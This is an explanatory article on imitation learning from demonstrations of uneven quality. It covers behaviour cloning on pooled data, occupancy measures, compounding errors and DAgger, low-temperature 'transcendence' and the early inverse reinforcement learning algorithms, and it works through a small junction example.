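# Imitation learning from demonstrations of varying quality: density matching and reward learning

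## The problem, its vocabulary and a worked example

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it, such as a person steering a robot arm by remote control, driving a car or playing a game. The recording contains the situation at each moment and the person's action, and the program fits a rule that maps situations to actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who can perform a task often cannot program a machine to perform it, in which case demonstrating the task is easier. In the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), the program improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. Somebody has to write that reward, and *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) warns that a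 badly designed one usually leads to unexpected behaviour.

ALVINN, a late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early success. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of five units and learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. Much later, the training of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started with a policy fitted to human play.

The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour is recorded. Much of the literature uses "expert" instead, which implies that the demonstrator does the task about as well as anyone could. In practice, the recordings often come from several people of unequal skill, and the learning program has no direct way to determine which of them to imitate.

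### Why demonstrations differ in quality

The most obvious cause of varying quality is differences in the demonstrators' skill. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected a widely used robotics dataset by having six people remotely operate simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were beginners, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The less proficient operators took longer. Differences in proficiency can also appear as noisy movement and mistakes, such as closing the gripper on nothing. Yet *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), which uses the same data as a test bed, describes all 300 demonstrations in each task's dataset as successes, so a label that recorded only success or failure would not distinguish the beginners from the experienced operators.

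In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with a humanoid robot at Siemens. Novices often completed the task but took detours, corrected themselves repeatedly or worked close to the robot's joint limits, and such episodes can make poor training data. Knowing what a good demonstration looks like did not help the novices much, because they had to coordinate many joints at once through a camera view with weak depth cues.

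The control device also affects the quality of demonstrations. In *COBALT*, Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people two devices each, drawn from smartphones, virtual-reality headsets, 3D mice and keyboards, and asked for successful demonstrations of four manipulation tasks. Keyboard users took 46 seconds on average, compared with 30 for phone users and 26 for headset users, and their translational movements were the jerkiest. Headset users were the fastest but had to restart 42% of the time, compared with 29% for phone users. The half of the participants who first took a short training course worked faster and restarted less often with every device. A slow, shaky recording may therefore reflect the keyboard, or the lack of half an hour's practice, more than a lasting lack of ability.

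Agarwal and colleagues later crowdsourced thousands of demonstrations in five days from more than 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries. Before training on the data, they filtered it by the length of the path the robot's hand had travelled, to remove wasteful trajectories. Crowdsourcing is attractive for its low cost and scale, but *CrowdMAPS* (2026) notes that a noisy demonstration can teach a learner less than an expert one.

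Even good demonstrators make mistakes, which Wu and colleagues attribute to limited attention and distractions. Their example is professional basketball, where footage of the American league would give a program training data with an average of 14.3 turnovers a game, plus mistakes that aren't counted. Quality therefore varies within a single recording as well as between people, and a method that grades whole trajectories will miss some of the variation within each one.

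Demonstrations can differ in manner but be equally good. For example, two equally good drivers may pass an obstacle on opposite sides. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) calls such demonstrations "diverse" and distinguishes them from "diverse-quality" ones, which vary in quality. The distinction is hard to apply when the learner has no access to the reward, because the demonstrations disagree in either case.

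### The assumption of a single expert

Most methods began with simpler assumptions about the demonstrators. Osa and colleagues observe that many methods implicitly assume all demonstrations come from one expert. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe a slightly looser assumption, under which there may be any number of demonstrators, but all of them draw actions from the same optimal policy, so it makes no difference who produced which recording. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still defines the field in terms of one or more "proficient agents", collectively called the expert, although the survey also covers methods that allow for suboptimal agents.

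The assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal is attractive because a program that copies such a demonstrator also does the task well, so nobody has to choose between the two goals. It also lets an observer infer preferences from behaviour, since whatever the expert did must have been worth doing. If the demonstrator is mediocre, copying no longer ensures good performance, and the observer can no longer make that inference. Wu and colleagues think the assumption hardly ever holds, because most of the demonstrations that people can get are imperfect or come from different policies.

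### States, actions, policies and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state *s*, such as the positions of a robot arm and a cup, and the learner takes an action *a*. The next state is *s′* with probability P(*s′*|*s*,*a*), which depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward *r*(*s*,*a*) for each state-action pair, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Some papers use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

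A policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if the rule stays the same over time and looks only at the current state. When a policy runs, it leaves behind a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = *r*(s₀,a₀) + γ·*r*(s₁,a₁) + γ²·*r*(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. In imitation learning, rewards exist in the sense that some behaviour is better than other behaviour, but the learner usually does not see them.

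One more quantity does much of the work in the theory. The occupancy measure of a policy tells how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ(*s*,*a*) = π(*a*|*s*) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = *s* | π),

that is, the discounted number of times the policy can expect to be in state *s*, multiplied by the chance that it takes action *a* there. In a task without end the values add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Multiplying them all by 1−γ gives an ordinary probability distribution, the form that Wu and colleagues use.

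### Three facts about occupancy measures

The expected return of a policy equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of occupancy times reward, Σ ρ(*s*,*a*)·*r*(*s*,*a*). Adding up expected rewards moment by moment gives the same total as counting how often each pair comes up and multiplying by its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function, including the true one, which nobody has written down.

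Valid occupancy measures form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy. To see why, imagine a coin toss before the start. On heads the learner follows policy 1 throughout, on tails policy 2. Its expected visits are then the average of the two policies' visits. This coin-tossing learner is not stationary, because it has to remember the toss, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the result that closes the gap: for any policy at all, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The algebra gives a second route. For nonnegative numbers to be a valid occupancy measure, one equation per state is enough,

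Σₐ ρ(*s*,*a*) = p₀(*s*) + γ · Σ P(*s*|*s′*,*a*)·ρ(*s′*,*a*),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (*s′*,*a*). Visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is a solution. When states and actions are finite in number, the set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it.

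A valid occupancy measure determines a unique stationary policy in the states that the policy visits. That policy is π(*a*|*s*) = ρ(*s*,*a*) / Σₐ′ ρ(*s*,*a′*). For example, if a policy visits a state 4 times in expectation and takes a given action on 3 of those visits, the probability of that action there is 3/4. In states that the policy never visits, the formula gives 0/0, and any action probabilities would do. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) gives all actions equal probability in those states.

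Pooled demonstrations are trajectories from several demonstrators merged into one dataset without labels. The pool's visit counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. This average is itself a valid occupancy measure and belongs to one stationary policy, so a group of good and bad demonstrators can't be distinguished from one middling demonstrator by visit counts alone. The pooled policy mixes the demonstrators' behavior in proportions that vary by state. Suppose that a good and a poor driver contribute equally many trips, and that the good driver spends 1% of the time on the hard shoulder and the poor one 9%. On the hard shoulder, the pooled policy then gives 90% of the weight to the poor driver's behavior and 10% to the good driver's. Whole trajectories contain more information than the counts, for example that the person who fumbled early on also fumbled later,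 but a method has to be designed to use it.

### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between how an expert solves a task and why the expert acts that way. Behaviour cloning and density matching address the "how", and inverse reinforcement learning addresses the "why".

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the recorded state, treating that action as correct. It needs no reward and no interaction with the environment, but small errors can lead the policy into states the data doesn't cover, where it makes more errors.

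Density matching, or distribution matching, means choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to that of the demonstrations. It uses a divergence to measure how far apart the two probability distributions are. The learner typically has to run its policy in the environment or a simulator to determine which states the policy visits.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses this reward to learn a policy. Ho and Ermon have formally linked this two-step procedure to density matching.

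IRL is one form of reward learning, in which the learner infers a reward and then optimises it. The learner can infer the reward from demonstrations or from judgements about behaviour, such as rankings.

### What a learner may know about quality

At one extreme the learner knows nothing about quality. It receives pooled demonstrations and has to treat them alike, or else guess.

A record of who produced each trajectory is a little more informative. Tangkaratt and colleagues use data that include an identification number for each demonstrator but no rating of skill. To infer skill, they assume that every demonstrator picks the action an optimal policy would pick, and that the less able ones then execute a noisy version of it. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because identification numbers only make it possible to see that two people behave differently, not which of them is more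 skilled.

A confidence score is the estimated probability that a demonstrated state-action pair came from the good demonstrator. Wu and colleagues argue that such scores can be easier to obtain than good demonstrations, since a basketball fan can recognise a good pass without being able to throw one. Their methods need scores for only part of the data.

Rankings ask for less precision. A judge looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, without having to say by how much.

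Sometimes the designer knows which measurable quantities are bad, such as time, fuel and collisions, but cannot say how many extra minutes are as bad as one collision. Ho and Ermon describe a class of cost functions that fits this case, in which the cost is a weighted sum of given quantities and the weights are unknown but never negative. Increasing any one of the quantities therefore never lowers the cost.

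Robotics research uses several of these signals. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) lists confidence scores, rankings, preference feedback and weights from a discriminator, which is a classifier trained to distinguish one source of behaviour from another. The human signals take effort to collect, and Tangkaratt and colleagues caution that in practice they can be too scarce or too noisy to rely on.

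### The junction

The differences between methods are easy to compute in a very small example. A driver comes to a junction and turns Left or Right, which ends the trip. Left gives a reward of 10 and Right gives a reward of 2. The learner sees the turns but not the rewards.

There are two demonstrators, A and B. A goes Left 90% of the time, for a mean return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. B goes Left 30% of the time, for a mean return of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The learner can receive an even mix of their trips, with half from each, or an uneven mix, with 20% from A and 80% from B.

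| Source of the trips | Left | Right | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 90% | 10% | 9.2 |
| Demonstrator B | 30% | 70% | 4.4 |
| Even mix (50% A, 50% B) | 60% | 40% | 6.8 |
| Uneven mix (20% A, 80% B) | 42% | 58% | 5.36 |

Because the example has one state and one decision, the occupancy measure is the pair of percentages in each row. The mean return is each turn's occupancy times its reward, summed over the two turns. Each mix's percentages and mean return are weighted averages of those for A and B.

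A hundred trips from the even mix would show about 60 Lefts and 40 Rights, as would a hundred trips from a single driver who goes Left 60% of the time. Each trip has only one turn, so a learner cannot use later behaviour to identify B's trips. In the uneven mix, the worse turn is more common, so a learner that follows the majority will choose it. The best possible policy always goes Left and earns 10, more than either demonstrator earns.

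## Behaviour cloning on pooled demonstrations

Behaviour cloning picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

Σ log π(*a*|*s*),

where the sum runs over all recorded state-action pairs. A policy scores very badly if it gives a recorded action a probability close to zero, because the logarithm then heads towards minus infinity. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this objective ubiquitous in practice, and supervised fine-tuning of language models uses it too.

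Behaviour cloning goes back to ALVINN, although the first version of that network was not trained on human driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. In his later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to predict the person's steering from the camera image. The target was a "hill" of activation across 30 output units, highest at the driver's steering direction and falling off on both sides. Pomerleau interpreted the hill as a probability density for the correct direction, which is close to fitting π(*a*|*s*), though he did not state the goal as a log-likelihood.

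Even this one driver made mistakes. The network trained on a buffer of 200 road scenes, and each new camera image displaced 15 old ones. Ten were the scenes the network already predicted best. Pomerleau chose the other five at random, because otherwise the buffer would slowly have filled with the driver's momentary steering errors, which the network could not learn to predict.

### Why the clone is an average

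Suppose the learner has 100 trips through the junction from the even mix, 60 Left and 40 Right. If the policy goes Left with probability *p*, the log-likelihood is 60·log *p* + 40·log(1−*p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 60/*p* = 40/(1−*p*), so *p* = 0.6. A's policy, with *p* = 0.9, would fit these trips much worse (−98.4 against −67.3 in natural logarithms), because it makes 40 Rights very improbable.

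The same holds in every state of a larger task. Let *q*(*a*) be the share of recorded visits to a state in which the demonstrator took action *a*. If the policy takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), its average log-likelihood in that state falls short of the best possible value by Σ *q*(*a*)·log(*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the best-fitting policy copies the recorded shares.

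In pooled data, those shares depend on who visits the state. Let *w*ᵢ be demonstrator *i*'s share of the trajectories and ρᵢ(*s*) the demonstrator's discounted number of visits to *s*. The clone is then

π̂(*a*|*s*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ·ρᵢ(*s*)·πᵢ(*a*|*s*) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ·ρᵢ(*s*).

Behaviour cloning on pooled demonstrations averages the demonstrators' action probabilities in each state, weighting each demonstrator by how often they visit that state. The poor driver spends nine times as long on the hard shoulder, so they get 90% of the weight there.

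The numerator is the pool's occupancy of the pair (*s*,*a*) and the denominator is its occupancy of the state, so the clone is the stationary policy that belongs to the mixed occupancy measure. Since return is occupancy times reward, summed,

return of the clone = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · (return of demonstrator *i*).

At the junction, this comes to 6.8 for the even mix and 5.36 for the uneven one. The clone does better than B and worse than A, and more trips in the same proportions would not change this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a one-step version of this result, in which a model that reproduces the data's probabilities never scores higher than the best expert if every expert labels the same inputs equally often.

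### What the result requires

The derivation assumes unlimited data, since the recorded shares vary by chance in a finite sample. At the junction the effect is small. After 100 trips from the even mix, the fitted share of Lefts has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which changes the return by about 0.4 in either direction.

It also needs a policy class flexible enough to represent the averaged probabilities in every state, and the state has to contain everything that matters to the outcome. For example, suppose one of two roads is always closed, each half the time, and a driver who can see the barrier always takes the open one. To a clone whose camera misses the barrier, the driver's choices look random. The clone therefore picks a road at random and runs into the barrier on half its trips, although the driver never did. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in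 *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, regard such gaps as common between people and robots, which differ in what they perceive and how they can move. A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and they argue that it therefore needs to interact with the environment.

The last condition concerns weights, because the occupancy measure gives a visit at time *t* the weight γᵗ, while the objective above counts every recorded step equally. In a task that ends, equal counting reproduces the demonstrators' average undiscounted return, but the discounted return can be higher or lower than theirs. Drawing the same number of time steps from each demonstrator, rather than the same number of trips, changes the weights again and reduces the influence of slow operators.

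### Averaging incompatible actions

Many controllers output one number, such as a steering angle, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the demonstrated one. The mean of the demonstrated numbers minimises this error. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the other half steer 20 degrees right. An angle of *m* degrees has an expected squared error of ½(*m*+20)² + ½(*m*−20)² = *m*² + 400, which is smallest at *m* = 0, so the trained controller steers straight into the obstacle. Steering 20 degrees either way would avoid it but has an expected squared error of 800, twice as large.

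This failure happens because the policy class allows only one peak. Minimising squared error is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of a bell curve of fixed width, which has a single peak. Maximising log-likelihood with a policy class that allowed two peaks would put half the probability on each side of the obstacle and none in the middle. The failure does not depend on unequal skill, and can happen even when both groups are excellent drivers.

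ALVINN could represent two peaks because it had a separate output unit for each steering direction. Pomerleau reported that at a fork in the road the network might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering command often oscillated between them. The later version steered towards the centre of the hill of activation around the most active unit. This gave finer steering without mixing in a distant second peak, but it did not make the network stay with one branch.

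### Compounding errors

Pomerleau recognised early that a clone has trouble correcting small errors because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. To supply the missing examples, he shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering target for each shifted view. A less steady driver would have demonstrated some recoveries naturally, but also the drifting that made them necessary.

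Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and suppose the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* appears because the clone has *T* chances to make its first mistake. The other appears because a mistake may leave the clone in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, each of which can cost 1. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. With *T* = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound equals the highest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online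 Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because on some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with *T*.

Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first clones the expert's trajectories. It then runs its own policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds these answers to the dataset and trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the dataset covers the states the learner reaches. The extra loss is then roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in those states and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to *T*.

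Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a person giving the correct steering. The ordinary clone did not improve with more laps of expert driving, since the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

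DAgger can change how much weight each demonstrator's labels get, but it does not make the labels better. If a randomly chosen demonstrator labels each state the learner reaches, each demonstrator's weight is *w*ᵢ everywhere instead of *w*ᵢρᵢ(*s*). On the hard shoulder, the good driver's weight rises from 10% to 50%. However, the demonstrators have to remain available during training.

Robotics researchers often use action chunking instead, where the policy predicts a block of several actions and carries them out before computing the next block. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough blocks limit compounding error, however long the task is, if the physical system is stable by itself. The benefit of chunking cannot come only from making fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral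 Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that "delayed" policies, which compute a new action at every step but predict it from an older state, performed about as well.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth is partly a result of how the earlier analysis measured error. That analysis showed that *n* trajectories reduce the error rate per step to around 1/*n*, then multiplied this rate by the number of steps, *T*, and by the largest possible loss of return, which is also *T* if every step can earn up to 1. Foster and colleagues prove that when the clone is trained by maximising the log-likelihood, the chance that it disagrees with the expert at least once in a trajectory falls at the rate 1/*n*. This error is already measured over the whole trajectory, so the factor of *T* for the number of steps is no longer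 needed.

Their argument depends on a symmetry. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. It is therefore enough to measure it on the expert's trips, which are the ones in the dataset. With probability at least 1−δ,

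return of the expert − return of the clone ≤ 8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where *R* is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. *T* does not appear. If success earns 1 point however long the task takes, the length has no effect. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows linearly.

The bound assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the set of candidates does not grow with *T*, which in practice means using one network for all time steps. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert online, including DAgger, can do better across all policy classes. If the candidates only approximate the expert's policy, dependence on the horizon can return. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall did not increase with longer episodes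 once Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards. It did increase in a task that required closing nested brackets, where longer sequences also need a more complex policy.

Foster and colleagues guarantee only that the clone comes close to whoever produced the data, whether or not that expert is good. Their analysis of experts who act partly at random is more relevant to pooled demonstrations, because the pool looks random wherever its members disagree, even if each of them is consistent. The clone's shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. When every step can earn a point, the number of trajectories needed may again grow with *T*². The theorem fits pooled data imperfectly because it assumes that one policy draws each action afresh, whereas in pooled data the same person produces a whole trajectory.

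### How a clone can beat its teachers

The clone described so far samples actions with the probabilities it has learned. A greedy clone instead always takes the most probable action. In the even mix that action is Left, so the greedy clone earns 10, more than A's 9.2. In the uneven mix the most probable action is Right, so the greedy clone earns 2, less than half of B's 4.4.

Between these extremes, a temperature parameter, τ, controls how strongly the policy favours its most probable actions. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the policy becomes greedy.

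| Temperature | Left, even mix | Return, even mix | Left, uneven mix | Return, uneven mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6.8 | 42% | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7.54 | 34% | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 9.86 | 4% | 2.31 |
| Greedy | 100% | 10 | 0% | 2 |

Lowering the temperature amplifies whichever action is most common in the pool. That action is Left when A contributes more than a third of the trips, and below that share the greedy clone collapses. The unlabelled data don't show whether A's share is above the threshold. Filtering or weighting the trips before cloning could correct the uneven mix, but this requires some information about quality.

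Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the demonstrators, and they use "transcendence" to mean that the model outscores the best demonstrator. They prove that transcendence occurs at a low enough temperature exactly when the greedy policy beats the best demonstrator. Their examples include a single demonstrator who sometimes answers at random, and a group of demonstrators who are each right about one kind of input and guess on the rest.

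They tested the idea on chess, using about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of a game, character by character. Three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

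At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model). The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was concentrated in a few positions, and in some it exceeded 5 points. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that different players blunder in different ways at key moments, so a model sampling at temperature 1 still plays some of those blunders, while a low temperature favours the better moves. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

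Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who blunders at random, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who blunders at random. Moves did vary less in the higher-rated datasets, but the measurement covers only positions that recur, mainly openings and endgames. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because there are only three datasets and they differ in skill as well as diversity. They also point out that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find ideas its teachers could not.

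### Shared errors and specialists

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the vote with errors they could control. They invented a network of facts about fictional entities, gave simulated experts a mixture of correct and false beliefs about them, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near that of the individual experts.

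The vote succeeded even though most votes were wrong, because the wrong votes were scattered over many entities and the right answer still received the most. At the junction there is only one wrong answer, so all of B's errors are the same. Abreu and colleagues observe that non-experts often share misconceptions, so real demonstrators may be closer to the junction case than to the simulation.

They also describe a way to beat every teacher without relying on a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. Suppose also that 80% of the questions each of them answers in the training data come from their own field. The clone then gives the lawyer's answers 80% of the weight on legal questions and scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It scores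 the same on cryptography questions.

This is consistent with the averaging result. The lawyer and the cryptographer also score 78% each on the questions they chose to answer. The clone beats them only because the test gives everyone the same questions. It has no such advantage at the junction, or in any task where all demonstrators start from the same distribution of situations. Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that a clone can beat both in this way only if, on average, each expert is more skilled in the situations where they supply more of the data. The opposite is true on the hard shoulder, where the worse driver supplies most of the data.

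Voting may also take far more data in long tasks. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who takes an action from a noise distribution with probability η at each step, and a learner that must match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of trajectories it needs grows roughly as 1/(1−η)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, even if it knows η and the noise distribution. With 10% noise, that factor is about 8 for 20 steps and about 38,000 for 100 steps, because very few recordings stay free of noise long enough to show what a good trajectory looks like near its end. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming unlimited data that cover every input.

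A pool of people differs from this model if its better members make few errors, because their recordings then stay clean to the end, although the learner still does not know which recordings those are. For the noisy expert, Sriraman and colleagues prove that it helps, much as in DAgger, if the learner runs its own policy and asks the expert about the states it reaches. The number of rounds it needs then grows only polynomially with *T*. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, learners trained this way clearly outperformed ordinary clones when the expert was noisy, and did about as well when it was not.

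## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward that demonstrators were pursuing from their recorded actions. A planner that uses this reward can outperform demonstrators who had the right goal but acted on it poorly. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because nobody can directly observe the rewards that people and animals pursue.

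The first IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator made no mistakes. Within eight years, researchers had replaced this assumption with a statistical model of demonstrators who make mistakes, and that model largely determines how IRL handles pooled data.

### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case, in which the learner is given the demonstrator's whole policy and the transition probabilities for every action, and assumes that the policy is optimal.

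Suppose the reward *R*(*s*) depends only on the state, and the actions are labelled so that the demonstrated action in every state is *a*₁. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from the demonstrator's next state. For all states at once, this is *V* = *R* + γ*P*₁*V*, where *P*₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under *a*₁. Solving for *V* gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

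The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to better next states. For every state *s* and every other action *a*,

(*P*₁(*s*) − *P*ₐ(*s*)) · (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *P*ₐ(*s*) is the row of next-state probabilities after action *a*. The reward in *s* itself drops out because the demonstrator collects it whichever action they take. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *n*(*k*−1) inequalities, all linear in *R*. For a driver who always goes Left at the junction, there is just one: the reward for Left must be at least the reward for Right.

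Any reward that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, satisfies all of the inequalities, because it makes every policy equally good. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a class of problems in which no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal. That class is empty, because a nonzero constant reward makes any policy optimal. They also distinguish, more usefully, between policies that some reward makes strictly best and policies that can at best tie with others.

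Inconsistent behaviour produces ties. If two junctions lead to the same two roads, and a driver takes the first road at one junction and the second at the other, the inequalities require each road to be at least as good as the other, so the roads must be equally good. A driver who chooses at random creates the same problem at a single junction. Going Left 60% of the time is optimal only if both turns earn the same, so applying the exact inequalities to the even mix would leave no preference between a reward of 10 and a reward of 2.

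### Selecting one reward

When a policy can be strictly best, infinitely many rewards make it so, and Ng and Russell added two criteria to select one. The first is a margin. In each state, they measure how much better the demonstrated action is than the next-best one, and they add up these differences over all states. The second is simplicity, which they enforce with a penalty on the total size of the rewards. The resulting problem is to maximise

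Σₛ minₐ (*P*₁(*s*) − *P*ₐ(*s*)) · (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* − λ · Σₛ |*R*(*s*)|

subject to the inequalities and to a cap, |*R*(*s*)| ≤ *R*max. Without the cap, multiplying all the rewards by a larger number could increase the margin forever. The penalty tends to set most rewards to exactly zero, leaving a few states that matter. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

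The criteria are reasonable, but they have little to do with what the demonstrator wants. Suppose a driver always goes Left, and the unknowns are the rewards for the two turns, each limited to between −10 and +10. If λ is below 1, the program assigns +10 to Left and −10 to Right, a gap of 20. If λ is above 1, it assigns zero to both. The true gap is 8, which can't be recovered from demonstrations in which the driver always goes Left.

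Komanduru and Honorio propose a variant that requires every inequality to hold by a margin of at least 1, which rules out the all-zero solution, and then minimises the total size of the rewards. They also show that if the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to 1/β², where β measures how clearly some reward of fixed total size can favour the demonstrated policy. Near a tie, β approaches zero and the number of samples needed grows without limit.

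Ng and Russell also handled the more realistic case in which the learner has a finite set of trajectories instead of the whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that their third algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The algorithm alternates between picking the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms all the policies found so far and adding the best policy for those weights to that set. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this version not very practical, though an important first step. The slides also describe replacing the hard inequalities with a soft penalty when no reward can make the demonstrated policy optimal. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal demonstrators as an important open problem.

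### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the alternating scheme but used it to find a policy that would do as well as the demonstrator under the correct reward, without needing to recover that reward. They also dropped the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal and assumed only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

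Their reward is linear in features, *R*(*s*) = *w*·φ(*s*). The vector φ(*s*) lists *k* measurable properties of the state, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The weights *w*, whose absolute values add up to at most 1, determine how much each property matters. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

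μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is simply *w*·μ(π). Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then, for any permitted weights,

|*w*·μ(π) − *w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖*w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

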